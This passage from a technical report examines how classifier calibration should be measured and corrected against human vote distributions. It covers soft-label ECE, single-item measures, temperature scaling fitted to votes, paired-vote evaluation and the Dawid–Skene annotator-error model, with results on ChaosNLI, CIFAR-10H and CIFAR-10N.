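To calculate the parts, one sorts the items into bins by the model's probability for each class k. In bin j, let n_j be the number of items, p̄_jk the model's mean probability and h̄_jk the mean vote share. Let h_ik be the vote share on item i, and h̄_k the mean vote share over all n items. Then

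reliability = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_j n_j (p̄_jk − h̄_jk)²

resolution = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_j n_j (h̄_jk − h̄_k)²

uncertainty = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_i (h_ik − h̄_k)²

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the model's bins separate items with different votes. Uncertainty depends only on the data.

Kohli calls this last part, the uncertainty, irreducible human disagreement, but its formula measures how much the vote shares differ *between* items. If every item had a 62/25/13 split, people would disagree about every item, yet the uncertainty would be zero. The uncertainty is also not a lower bound on the Brier score, because a model that matched every item's votes would have a score of zero.

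| Training target | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.033 | 0.160 | 0.247 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.012 | 0.161 | 0.247 |
| Vote shares | 0.005 | 0.171 | 0.247 |

Smoothing improved reliability by 0.021, three quarters of the 0.028 improvement from vote shares. But it improved resolution by only 0.001, less than a tenth of the 0.011 improvement from vote shares and smaller than the variation between training runs.

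Recalibration that removed all of the majority-label model's reliability error without changing its resolution would lower its Brier score from 0.118 to 0.247 − 0.160 = 0.087. This is still higher than the 0.079 that the model trained on vote shares scored without recalibration. A model that gave every item the average vote shares would have perfect reliability but no resolution, so it would score 0.247, more than twice the majority-label model's score.

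*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) found that existing calibration methods can improve calibration scores while degrading refinement, which corresponds to resolution in this report.

Resolution, however, measures more than whether a model can identify the items that divide people. Most of a model's resolution comes from separating items that people mostly label "entailment" from those they mostly label "contradiction", which it can do without predicting how divided people are on either. Kohli writes that a model with the same uncertainty on every item, as under label smoothing, would have a resolution of about zero, but the smoothed model's was 0.161. Entropy correlation ignores which label ranks first, and the gap between smoothing and vote shares is much wider on that measure.

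## Measuring and correcting calibration against human votes

Sampled-label ECE and soft-label ECE fix majority-label ECE by comparing confidence with human votes, while keeping the bins. Three measures from Baan and colleagues fix it by removing the bins and comparing each prediction with the votes on that item.

### Sampled-label and soft-label ECE

Sampled-label ECE is ordinary ECE that treats one random human vote per item as the correct answer. Tao and colleagues calculate it with 15 equal-width bins and average it over 100 draws.

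Soft-label ECE needs no random draws. It replaces the accuracy in each bin with a vote share:

soft-label ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |share(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here share(B_m) is the average, over the items in bin m, of the share of people who chose the model's top class. Leznik's SMECE is a two-class version that bins items by the model's probability of "yes" and compares the average probability in each bin with the average share of "yes" votes. Kohli's Dist-ECE makes the same comparison for every class and averages over the classes, so it also covers the model's second and third choices.

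With unlimited items, sampled-label and soft-label ECE are equal, because the expected accuracy in each bin is share(B_m). On a finite test set, sampled-label ECE is higher on average, because taking the absolute value turns some of the random variation in the sampled labels into measured error.

Suppose each vote share comes from v votes, and let h be the true share for the model's answer. In a bin of n items, the average share then varies by chance with a variance of

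(Var(h) + E[h(1 − h)]/v) / n

Var(h) reflects real differences between the items in the bin, and the other term reflects chance in the votes. More votes reduce only the chance term, while more items reduce both. Sampled-label ECE corresponds to v = 1, which is consistent with Leznik's proof that SMECE equals ordinary ECE when every label is 0 or 1.

Both scores can be zero for a model that doesn't match the votes on any item, because they still average over groups. In Kohli's experiment, for example, label smoothing with α = 0.3 cut Dist-ECE from 0.090 to 0.050, about two thirds of the way to the 0.031 of the model trained on vote shares, but did not improve entropy correlation. Over nine combinations of data split and random seed, training on vote shares always beat the best smoothed model on KL divergence, Brier score and entropy correlation, but beat it on Dist-ECE in only six.

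### Three measures for single items

Baan and colleagues propose these measures:

- **DistCE** is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the vote shares.
- **EntCE** is the entropy of the model's distribution minus the entropy of the votes, so it is positive if the model is more uncertain than people are.
- **RankCS** is the share of items on which the model ranks the classes in the same order as the votes.

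Only DistCE requires the whole distribution to match. EntCE ignores which class has which probability, and RankCS ignores the size of the probabilities. RankCS also needs a rule for ties, which the paper doesn't specify. Ties are common in three-class tasks because the two classes without votes tie on every unanimous item.

The next table shows all these measures for the three models from the earlier two-class example. People agree on half the items and split 60/40 on the rest. Model A's probabilities match the vote shares, while Models B and C have constant confidences of 0.99 and 0.80.

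| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled-label ECE, 1,000 random items | 0.009 | 0.19 | 0.010 |
| Soft-label ECE, 1,000 random items | 0 | 0.19 | 0.005 |
| Either score, unlimited items | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Mean DistCE | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute EntCE (nats) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| RankCS | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean KL divergence | 0 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Model A scores best on both DistCE and EntCE, but neither metric distinguishes B from C. Any fixed confidence between 0.60 and 1.00 gives a mean DistCE of 0.20 here, because a change that brings it closer to the votes on half the items moves it away from them by the same amount on the other half. KL divergence distinguishes B from C because it heavily penalises near-certainty on the split items.

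### Scoring with only a few votes per item

Baan and colleagues describe DistCE as a proper scoring rule, but with only a few votes per item it can favour a model that is too certain, as explained earlier.

The table compares two models on a two-class item to which 90% of people would answer "yes". One model outputs the true 0.90 and the other outputs 1.00. The table gives each model's average score when the vote shares are calculated from different numbers of votes.

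| Votes per item | DistCE, output 0.90 | DistCE, output 1.00 | Brier score, output 0.90 | Brier score, output 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.118 | 0.100 | 0.036 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.022 |

If 90% of people would answer "yes" to an item, 59% of five-person panels will do so unanimously. A model that predicts "yes" with complete certainty then gets a lower expected DistCE than one that predicts the true 90%, and this reverses only with seven or more votes. The reason is that, in a two-class task, expected DistCE is lowest at the median of the vote shares that panels could produce, which can differ from the true share. DistCE is therefore unreliable on the many datasets with three to five votes per item. The Brier score avoids this problem because random variation in the votes adds the same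 amount to every model's expected score.

Estimating entropy also takes many votes. Panels of five voters drawn from a population that splits 60/40 have an average entropy of 0.56 nats, compared with 0.67 for the population, so EntCE would make a perfect model look too uncertain. On ChaosNLI, Kohli found that the entropy of three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100, compared with 0.74 for ten votes and 0.85 for 20.

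### Why majority labels make the temperature too low

The choice of label also affects attempts to correct a model's confidence. Temperature scaling usually minimises the average of −log(p) for the majority label. Let b = 1/T, so that a higher b means a lower temperature. For an item with raw scores z_k, probabilities p_k at the current temperature and label y, the slope of the loss is

d(loss)/db = Σ_k p_k z_k − z_y

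This slope is the average raw score, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the label's raw score, z_y. If the label is the model's top class, z_y is the highest score and the slope is never positive. Lowering the temperature then reduces the loss, however confident the model already is. Only items whose label has a raw score below the weighted average push the temperature up, and those are items the model gets wrong.

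If the target is the vote shares h_k, the average score Σ_k h_k z_k replaces z_y. For example, raw scores of 1.56, 0.65 and 0 give probabilities of 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13 at T = 1. The best temperature for that item is exactly 1 if the target is a 62/25/13 vote split, but as close to zero as possible if the target is the majority label alone.

Over a whole dataset, the majority-label temperature is lower than the vote-based one whenever z_y is higher on average than Σ_k h_k z_k, which is usually true for a reasonably accurate model. Tao and colleagues prove a similar result for a cluster of disputed items on which the model's confidence exceeds the vote share. They write that unambiguous items provide the opposing pull, but the slope shows that the pull comes from errors, since a correct answer on a unanimous item also lowers the temperature.

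#### A dataset with one disputed cluster

Tao and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial points in three clusters on a plane. Everyone gives the left cluster label 0 and the right cluster label 2. In the middle cluster, 70% of people choose label 1 and 30% choose label 2, so the majority label is always 1. They trained a small neural network on majority labels, then fitted three corrections on a separate set of points that also had majority labels.

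| Correction | Majority-label ECE | Sampled-label ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three corrections lowered majority-label ECE and raised sampled-label ECE. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the network more confident everywhere. Most of the remaining error was in the middle cluster. If the clusters are equally large, a network that was always completely certain would be off by 0.30 on a third of the points. Its sampled-label ECE would then be 10%, close to the scores in the table.

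### Fitting the correction to real votes

Tao and colleagues then used real votes to fit corrections. They divided CIFAR-10H into 5,000 images for fitting and 5,000 for testing, and split ChaosNLI's 3,113 sentence pairs in half. The table shows sampled-label ECE for two image classifiers and two language models. Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible correction than temperature scaling, calculates each new class score from a weighted sum of all the old ones.

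| Correction | Fitted to | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10H | ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10H | RoBERTa-large, ChaosNLI | DeBERTa-v3, ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.97% | 4.99% | 27.79% | 35.97% |
| Temperature scaling | Majority labels | 4.29% | 4.48% | 10.55% | 11.63% |
| Dirichlet calibration | Majority labels | 4.46% | 4.70% | 11.55% | 12.69% |
| Temperature scaling | One random vote per item | 1.45% | 0.81% | 2.82% | 3.20% |
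| Temperature scaling | All votes | 1.51% | 0.85% | 3.22% | 3.45% |
| Dirichlet calibration | All votes | 1.25% | 0.72% | 2.57% | 3.19% |

Unlike in the artificial example, temperature scaling on majority labels helped all four models, because they started out overconfident even when measured against those labels, but it corrected too little. Fitting to votes instead raised the temperature from 2.03 to 3.18 for ResNet-50 and from 3.81 to 5.28 for DeBERTa. Dirichlet calibration, which has many more parameters, did slightly worse than a single temperature when fitted to majority labels but better when fitted to votes. The choice of target therefore mattered more than the flexibility of the correction.

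After fitting to votes, the calibration errors on ChaosNLI are too close to the noise level to rank the methods. With about 1,560 test items and the ten bins that three-class confidences can occupy, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average expected calibration error close to 3%. Fitting to one vote per item appears to work better than fitting to all 100. Tao and colleagues suggest that single votes help prevent overfitting, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

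#### One vote per item

One random vote per image is enough to fit the temperature because its expected loss equals the loss against the full vote shares. Each vote is very noisy, but temperature scaling estimates only one number from thousands of votes. On CIFAR-10H, repeated fits with one vote per image gave temperatures of 3.17 ± 0.04, compared with 3.18 for all votes. About 250 images were enough to bring sampled-label ECE below 2%.

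The vote must come from a randomly chosen annotator, so this correction requires a dataset that publishes individual annotations, even if each item has only one, rather than just majority labels. Collecting more votes and reducing them to a majority label makes the correction worse. Tao and colleagues found that sampled-label ECE after ordinary temperature scaling rose with the number of annotators, because the majority label became less like a random vote.

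They also propose a method for datasets that have only majority labels. It computes the average probability the model gives to classes other than the majority label, then spreads that amount evenly over all classes in every target. This lowered sampled-label ECE to between 1.6% and 4.2% for the four models above. But the amount of smoothing comes from the model's own uncorrected confidence, so it matches human disagreement only by chance. By contrast, smoothing every target by a fixed 10% raised the ECE of ResNet-50 to 7.4%.

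#### Small gains on single items

Fitting to votes instead of majority labels improved KL divergence much less than it improved sampled-label ECE. Tao and colleagues report cross-entropy with the votes, which changes by the same amount as KL divergence. For RoBERTa, cross-entropy fell from 1.384 to 0.886 with majority-label temperature scaling and to 0.862 with votes. Majority labels achieved 95% of the reduction that votes did for RoBERTa, and a little over 80% for the two CIFAR-10H models.

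Temperature scaling on majority labels also left larger errors on items with more disagreement. On CIFAR-10H, the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of human votes for its answer was about 2% on the clearest images and 18% on the most disputed ones. On ChaosNLI, the gap was between 19% and 25% at every level of disagreement.

Sampled-label ECE and cross-entropy can rank corrections differently, as the results for isotonic regression show. When fitted to votes, it gave ResNet-50 the lowest ECE of any method, 0.72%, but a cross-entropy of 0.340, compared with 0.293 for temperature scaling on the same votes. On ChaosNLI, it lowered RoBERTa's ECE to 2.65%, but its cross-entropy of 0.934 was worse than the 0.886 from temperature scaling on majority labels. This version of isotonic regression fits only the relationship between confidence and the top class's vote share, so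 it doesn't account for how well the other classes' probabilities match the votes.

The Brier scores in the same study are harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues define them as squared distances from the vote shares, but their best ChaosNLI score is 0.509. A model that gave every item the average vote shares would score only 0.247 on Kohli's ChaosNLI test set. The reported scores are consistent with measuring distance from single random votes instead, which would add the annotators' disagreement to every model's score.

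#### Simulated doctors

Tao and colleagues also report results on two sets of skin images, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, but they used no real votes for either. For each ISIC image, they simulated the votes of nine dermatologists, using a table of how often doctors confuse one condition with another. For example, each simulated vote on an image labelled as melanoma had a 73% chance of being "melanoma" and a 14% chance of being "mole".

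| Model and dataset | Temperature from majority labels | Temperature from simulated votes |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4, ISIC 2019 | 18.72% | 9.76% |
| ViT-S/16, ISIC 2019 | 17.04% | 7.10% |
| ResNet-18, DermaMNIST | 22.25% | 5.13% |
| ViT-S/16, DermaMNIST | 24.65% | 3.29% |

The simulations gave every image with the same diagnosis the same chance of disagreement, however clear or blurred it was. The sampled-label ECE scores in the table therefore show that the method can correct for a given average level of disagreement in each class, but not how well it would work with real doctors, who disagree more about some melanomas than others. The paper's headline result is that Dirichlet calibration on votes cuts the error by 55% to 87%. Both ends of that range come from the simulations. With real votes, the reduction was 71% to 84%.

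### A second test of vote-based temperatures

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to vote shares. It tested three image classifiers on CIFAR-10H and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. In all nine cases, the vote-based temperature was higher and gave a better Brier score against the vote shares. The improvement was only 0.002 to 0.003 on CIFAR-10H. The table gives the language results.

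| Model, part of ChaosNLI | Accuracy | Brier score: single labels → votes | Majority-label ECE: single labels → votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 75% | 0.184 → 0.140 | 0.091 → 0.130 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 71% | 0.206 → 0.156 | 0.108 → 0.099 |
| BERT-large, SNLI | 53% | 0.318 → 0.265 | 0.155 → 0.060 |
| DistilBERT, MultiNLI | 50% | 0.302 → 0.169 | 0.241 → 0.041 |
| BERT-base, MultiNLI | 53% | 0.284 → 0.165 | 0.204 → 0.054 |
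| BERT-large, MultiNLI | 52% | 0.232 → 0.158 | 0.149 → 0.054 |

The two temperatures differ in more than the type of label used to fit them. Dogah fitted the single-label temperature to separate validation data by log-likelihood, and the vote-based temperature to half of the ChaosNLI or CIFAR-10H items by Brier score, which is also the test measure. In five of the six language cases, the vote-based temperature lowered even majority-label ECE. One would expect majority-label ECE to rise if the type of label were the only difference.

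Much of the improvement probably comes from fitting the temperature to ChaosNLI's unusually disputed items. For these language models, the temperature fitted to votes was 2.2 to 3.5 times the one fitted to single labels. Tao and colleagues fitted both temperatures to the same ChaosNLI items with the same type of loss and found a ratio of only 1.4 for DeBERTa, so their study is better evidence for the effect of using votes instead of single labels.

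The evidence is weak for Dogah's other conclusion, that the benefit of votes grows with model size. The improvement grew from 0.045 to 0.053 on the SNLI part but shrank from 0.134 to 0.074 on the MultiNLI part. Dogah sets the MultiNLI result aside because those models were only 50% to 53% accurate, but the largest model on the SNLI part was no more accurate.

### What two votes on the same item reveal

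When a recalibrated model gives items a confidence of 0.80, people may split 80/20 on each one, or the model may be giving the same confidence to items that everyone agrees on and items that split 60/40, as Model C does. One vote per item can't distinguish these cases, because 80% of votes match the model's answer in both. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) show in *Experts Don't Cheat* that two independent votes per item can.

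If every item splits 80/20, both votes match the model's answer 0.80² = 64% of the time. If half the items are unanimous and half split 60/40, both match (1 + 0.36)/2 = 68% of the time. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the true vote shares among items that the model treats alike:

P(both votes are k) − P(one vote is k)² = E[h_k²] − (E[h_k])² = Var(h_k)

For a calibrated model, this variance is also the mean squared error of its probabilities, and it measures the uncertainty due to the model. The rest of the uncertainty comes from human disagreement, which would remain even if the model predicted the vote shares exactly.

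Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict both votes together, then check how much its prediction for one vote changes when it is given the other. If the model already predicts an item's vote shares correctly, the other vote should not change its prediction, because the two annotators answer independently. A model in Model C's position should raise its probability for a label from 0.80 to 0.68/0.80 = 0.85 after a vote for that label, because the vote makes it more likely that the item is unanimous. Multiplying the increase by the original probability gives the variance again: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04.

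They prove that a model is calibrated on pairs of votes if and only if it correctly reports both the average vote shares and their variance for the items it treats alike. The proof requires no assumption about how people vote, but a trained model may not be calibrated on pairs. Some of their models predicted negative variances, which are impossible, so they added a penalty to discourage such predictions.

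#### Results on CIFAR-10H

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on half of CIFAR-10H, where they could check the predicted errors against more than 50 votes per image. They also made a harder version with extra classes and scrambled pixels in the centre of each image. For each method, the table compares the predicted and actual squared error, summed over the classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10H: predicted | CIFAR-10H: actual | Harder version: predicted | Harder version: actual |
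|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats all uncertainty as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs of votes, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs of votes, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a network design meant to give better uncertainty estimates. With pairs of votes, it predicted its own error almost exactly in both versions. The eight separately trained networks predicted the same small error in both, although their actual error nearly tripled. Their ordinary calibration error against the votes was 0.03 in both versions, so it did not reveal the increase either.

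#### Evaluating any model with pairs

Pairs of votes can also test a model that never trained on them. Let p be the model's probability for a class, and let y_1 and y_2 be 1 if the corresponding vote is for that class and 0 otherwise. The votes are independent, so for an item with true share h,

E[(y_1 − p)(y_2 − p)] = (h − p)²

Averaging this product over the test set gives an unbiased estimate of the mean squared distance between the model's predictions and the true vote shares, even though no item has more than two votes. RankECE, described earlier, multiplies the same kind of differences but takes them from two items with similar confidence. It therefore detects only calibration error, whereas using two votes on the same item also detects when the model gives similar confidence to items with different vote shares.

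In the three-model example, the average product would be 0 for Model A, 0.076 for Model B and 0.040 for Model C. With 1,000 items, each estimate would typically be off by less than 0.01, so 2,000 votes would be enough to rank the three models correctly.

Johnson and colleagues use this product in two-class tasks to check a model's predictions of its own squared error. They widen the model's error margins to match if the products are larger on average than the predicted errors. The resulting margins hold for at least a chosen share of items, even if the model is badly calibrated, but they can be very wide. A predicted squared error of 0.04 gives a 95% margin of ±0.89, which covers nearly all possible probabilities, while 0.0004 gives ±0.09.

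### How many votes each task needs

One vote per item is enough to fit a temperature. Later studies have tested how many votes other tasks need, and Kohli found that training a model to recognise disputed items takes many more. The table shows how much of the improvement from 100 votes per item remained when the training labels came from fewer votes.

| Votes per training item | Share of the improvement in KL divergence | Share of the improvement in entropy correlation |
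|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Kohli explains that KL divergence depends mostly on the largest vote share, which a few votes estimate fairly well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares. The pattern was similar on DICES-990, a set of conversations that people rated as safe or unsafe. There, three votes gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence and 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Kohli always used all 100 votes per validation item to decide when to stop training on ChaosNLI.

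Another way to reduce the number of votes needed is to collect more information in each one. In *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme use ratings from two or three people per sentence pair, who estimate the probability that the hypothesis is true. To compare a model with these ratings, they convert its distribution into one number by counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.2 and contradiction as 0.

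Jiang and colleagues compared five models with both the ratings and the 100 votes per item on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. The models ranked in the same order by average error against the ratings as by average error against the vote shares, with RoBERTa-large trained on several inference datasets first and an untrained classifier last. The ratings cannot replace votes completely, because different distributions can convert to the same number. A unanimous vote for "neutral" converts to 0.2, and so does a split of 20% "entailment" and 80% "contradiction". They note that such splits between opposite labels are rare in ChaosNLI.

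## When the spread of human votes is a good target

Soft-label ECE, KL divergence and temperatures fitted to votes all use the spread of human votes as the target for a model's predictions. That makes sense if the disagreement comes from the item itself. But if one answer is right and some voters got it wrong, a model that matches the votes reproduces their mistakes.

### Disagreement as information and as error

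In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue that disagreement between annotators is information. They asked crowdworkers which relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expresses between two medical terms. Votes tended to split on vague sentences, so the split showed how clear a sentence was. They also found that stricter guidelines raise agreement without improving the labels, because annotators have to make choices they may not believe. One project's guidelines told annotators to treat locations as fixed, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from Washington counted as placing her in Washington.

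In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that disagreement on natural language inference very often persisted when they collected more ratings or gave raters more context, which suggests that it was not only noise.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, separates plausible differences between annotators from errors such as slips of attention. Telling the two apart is still an open problem. Plank accepts that a single correct answer makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird, but not for whether a comment is toxic. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) review research from 2020 to 2025 and criticise the habit of treating disagreement as technical noise, which they call a "consensus trap".

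The opposing view comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. Their model gives each item one true class and each annotator a fixed set of error rates. If annotators make their errors independently, then

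P(true class is k | votes) ∝ π_k × Π_j P(annotator j's vote | true class is k)

Here π_k is the frequency of class k, and the product runs over the annotators. The algorithm starts with rough guesses at the true classes, uses them to estimate each annotator's error rates, and then uses those rates to improve the guesses. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. *Whose Vote Should Count More* also estimates how difficult each image is, and recovers the labels better than a majority vote does.

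The same votes can give very different probabilities under the two views. Suppose ten people split 6–4 between two equally common classes, and each person is right 80% of the time. Under the Dawid–Skene model, the odds for the majority's answer are (0.8/0.2)^(6−4), or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%, while the vote share is only 60%. If 100 people split 60–40, the model would give the majority's answer a probability above 99.9% even if each person were right only 60% of the time.

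Kohli saw this effect on DICES-350, a set of conversations that more than 100 people each rated as safe or unsafe. The Dawid–Skene model gave its top answer a probability above 99% on 98% of the items. With ten votes per item, the entropy of its probabilities correlated at only 0.23 with the entropy of all the votes, compared with 0.63 for the entropy of the raw shares of the same ten votes. Kohli notes that this comparison treats the full vote distribution as the truth, so it penalises the model for doing what its designers intended. The comparison shows that the method discards disagreement, but it doesn't show whether that disagreement was worth keeping.

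### An ambiguous sentence, a biopsy and a capital city

In one of Aroyo and Welty's sentences, antibiotics were scarce during the Second World War, so people used DDT to control the insects that spread typhus. When asked how the sentence relates antibiotics to typhus, some annotators chose "treats" and others chose "prevents". A careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it. The spread of votes is a good target here because looking up the medical facts would not settle which relation the sentence expresses. For another sentence, which describes antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, every annotator chose "treats".

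For skin lesions, a biopsy result is a better target than the spread of doctors' votes because it can show what the lesion was. Suppose dermatologists split 60/40 between melanoma and a harmless mole on each of 100 lesions, and biopsies find melanoma in 85 of them. A model that gives each lesion a 0.60 probability of melanoma has a KL divergence of zero from the doctors' votes, but it understates the risk by 25 percentage points. Ordinary ECE should therefore be computed with the biopsy result as the correct answer. The majority label would also be a poor target because it would count all 100 lesions as melanoma.

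The doctors' votes are still useful evidence about the lesion, and they are the right target for predicting whether a second doctor would agree with the first. Biopsy results can also be uncertain. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) illustrates expert disagreement by citing a study of how pathologists read breast biopsies.

The majority is wrong on some factual questions. In an experiment described by MIT, Prelec, Seung and McCoy asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. A model that matched these votes would assign more than half the probability to the wrong answer. The votes are a good target for a model that predicts what people believe, but not for one that answers questions about geography.

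The Dawid–Skene model can fail here too, because the voters share a misconception and so do not err independently. Adding more such voters would make the model more confident in the wrong answer. It could identify the right answer only if the same people answered enough other questions to show which of them know their state capitals.

Prelec and colleagues instead asked people to predict how others would vote, then chose the answer that was more popular than predicted. This method requires predictions that ordinary vote counts don't include. Princeton Engineering explains that when the correct answer was "no", people who knew it expected many others to get it wrong, so nearly everyone predicted a high share of "yes" votes. If people predict 75% "yes" on average and only 65% vote that way, the method chooses "no". MIT reports that the method made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer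 whose voters were most confident on average.

### Calibration when the labels are unreliable

When there is one true answer but only fallible annotators, errors in the labels distort calibration scores. Suppose an annotator labels 80% of animals as animals but also labels 10% of vehicles as animals. In a bin where 60% of the images show animals, the share of "animal" votes will be

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.52

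A model that correctly gives these images a 0.60 probability of being animals then looks overconfident by 8 percentage points. More images would not remove this error, and Hanada and Futami show that averaging several annotators' votes or taking the majority does not remove it in general.

They correct it by reversing the calculation. If a is the chance that an annotator wrongly says "animal" and b is the chance of rightly saying so, the true share is

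(vote share − a) / (b − a)

In the example, this gives (0.52 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.60. Hanada and Futami find a and b without true labels by using the Dawid–Skene model, which needs at least three annotators per item. Two are enough if the proportions of the true classes differ between items with high and low model scores.

They tried the method on CIFAR-10N, which has three new human labels for each of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles, and used histogram binning to recalibrate the predictions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The table gives the calibration error against three standards.

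| Recalibration | Against CIFAR-10's original labels | Against vote shares | Against corrected votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.13% | 2.83% | 2.44% |
| Fitted to vote shares | 4.35% | 0.45% | 4.70% |
| Fitted to corrected votes | 0.47% | 4.29% | 0.48% |

Fitting to the votes nearly eliminated soft-label ECE but doubled the error against the original labels. Fitting to the corrected votes had the opposite effect. Whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle is usually a matter of fact, so the original labels are the better standard here and the low soft-label ECE is misleading.

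In a second test, Hanada and Futami simulated two to four annotators on four datasets of tabular records. Histogram binning fitted to the uncorrected votes raised the average ECE against the original labels from 8.03% to 10.05%, whereas the corrected version lowered it to 1.37%. The simulated annotators made exactly the kind of errors that the method assumes. Corrected temperature scaling still raised the ECE on one dataset, from 10.65% to 12.09%.

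The method assumes that annotators are equally likely to err on every item of the same true class, whatever score the model gives it. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on blurred images than on clear ones, and earlier research on CIFAR-10N found that errors depend on the image. Hanada and Futami also say that their method requires one meaningful true answer. It would treat a reasonable reading of the DDT sentence as a mistake.

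### What a vote share mixes together

A 60/40 split between labels A and B could arise in several ways:

- **Ambiguity:** the item has two reasonable readings, and 60% of people settle on A.
- **Carelessness:** A is clearly right, but some annotators click at random.
- **Values:** people agree on what a comment means but not on whether it is toxic.
- **Groups:** 60% of the annotators come from a population that always chooses A, and 40% from one that always chooses B.

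Carelessness alone rarely explains an even split. If every attentive annotator chooses A, 80% of annotators would have to click at random to produce a 60/40 split. Only 10% would have to do so to turn a unanimous item into a 95/5 split, so carelessness is a bigger problem on clear items, where it can look like a small minority view.

Vote totals cannot separate these causes, but individual votes can help. Aroyo and Welty mark workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and rarely agree with any other worker, which protects minorities who share a view. They first remove the least clear sentences so that workers aren't penalized for being given a confusing batch. Plank urges researchers to publish each annotator's votes, with background information where they can do so responsibly. ChaosNLI provides only totals, so researchers cannot check it this way for groups who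 share a view.

A vote share also doesn't measure how uncertain each person is. If everyone thinks A is 60% likely and votes for the likelier answer, A gets every vote. Votes may split 60/40 even among people who are each certain of their answer.

Pavlovic and colleagues measured each annotator's uncertainty directly. For each image of a handwritten digit, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for all ten digits. An annotator who answered "yes" to 7 and "unsure" to 1 counted as two thirds for 7 and one third for 1, and the soft label was the average over annotators. On some images, a few people said they were unsure even though everyone's choices agreed. Across images, the share of unsure annotators had a rank correlation of about 0.76 with the entropy of the soft label. Part of this correlation arises because "unsure" answers are used to calculate the soft label.

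#### Different annotators, different targets

If two groups always choose different labels, the vote share depends entirely on how many people researchers recruit from each. A model that matches a 60/40 panel perfectly would be wrong by 10 percentage points for a panel with equal numbers from both groups, even though each group still chooses the same label.

Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts and crowdworkers can label the same sentence differently. One sentence mentions a relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease without saying what it is. Experts marked the relationship as "causes" because they already knew that one causes the other, while crowdworkers read the sentence more literally and marked no relation. Votes can also change over time. Aroyo and Welty suggest that annotators looking for terrorists in text would have labelled Osama bin Laden differently before and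 after 2001.

Different populations do not always disagree. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited people from France, Germany and the United States because handwriting styles differ, for instance in how people write 1 and 7, but found no notable regional differences.

### Relabelled digits

Pavlovic and colleagues separated the benefit of soft labels from that of corrected majority labels. Correction changed the label on about 3% of their MNIST images and 33% of their artificial digits. The team picked images to cover easy, hard and ambiguous cases, so these rates don't describe the full datasets.

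The earlier comparison of their results used KL divergence on disputed images. The next table shows how many percentage points LeNet's accuracy against the new majority labels rose or fell with each change of training labels.

| Test images | From original to new majority labels | From new majority labels to soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| MNIST, disputed | −0.2 | +2.9 |
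| Artificial, unanimous | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Artificial, disputed | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Most of the improvement on unanimous artificial digits came from correcting the labels. This is even clearer in the KL divergence on those images, which fell from 0.529 to 0.266 with the new majority labels and only slightly further, to 0.262, with soft labels. Comparing soft labels only with the original labels would have made them seem responsible for the whole improvement. Two simpler networks did gain from soft labels on the same images, so the result does not hold for every network design.

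Changing the test labels also reversed the ranking of the two training methods. On disputed artificial digits, LeNet scored 88% against the original labels when trained on them and 59% when trained on soft labels. Against the new labels, it scored 56% and 65%, respectively. Another model had generated the original labels for these blended images, and no writer had intended a particular digit, so human perception is a reasonable standard.

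MNIST is less straightforward because its labels come from the writing process. Pavlovic and colleagues note that a digit someone wrote as a 7 is a 7 by intention, even if most people read it as a 1. Sorting post depends on the digit the writer intended, so some of the 3% of changed labels may have replaced a correct answer with a common misreading.

### How far a few votes can stray

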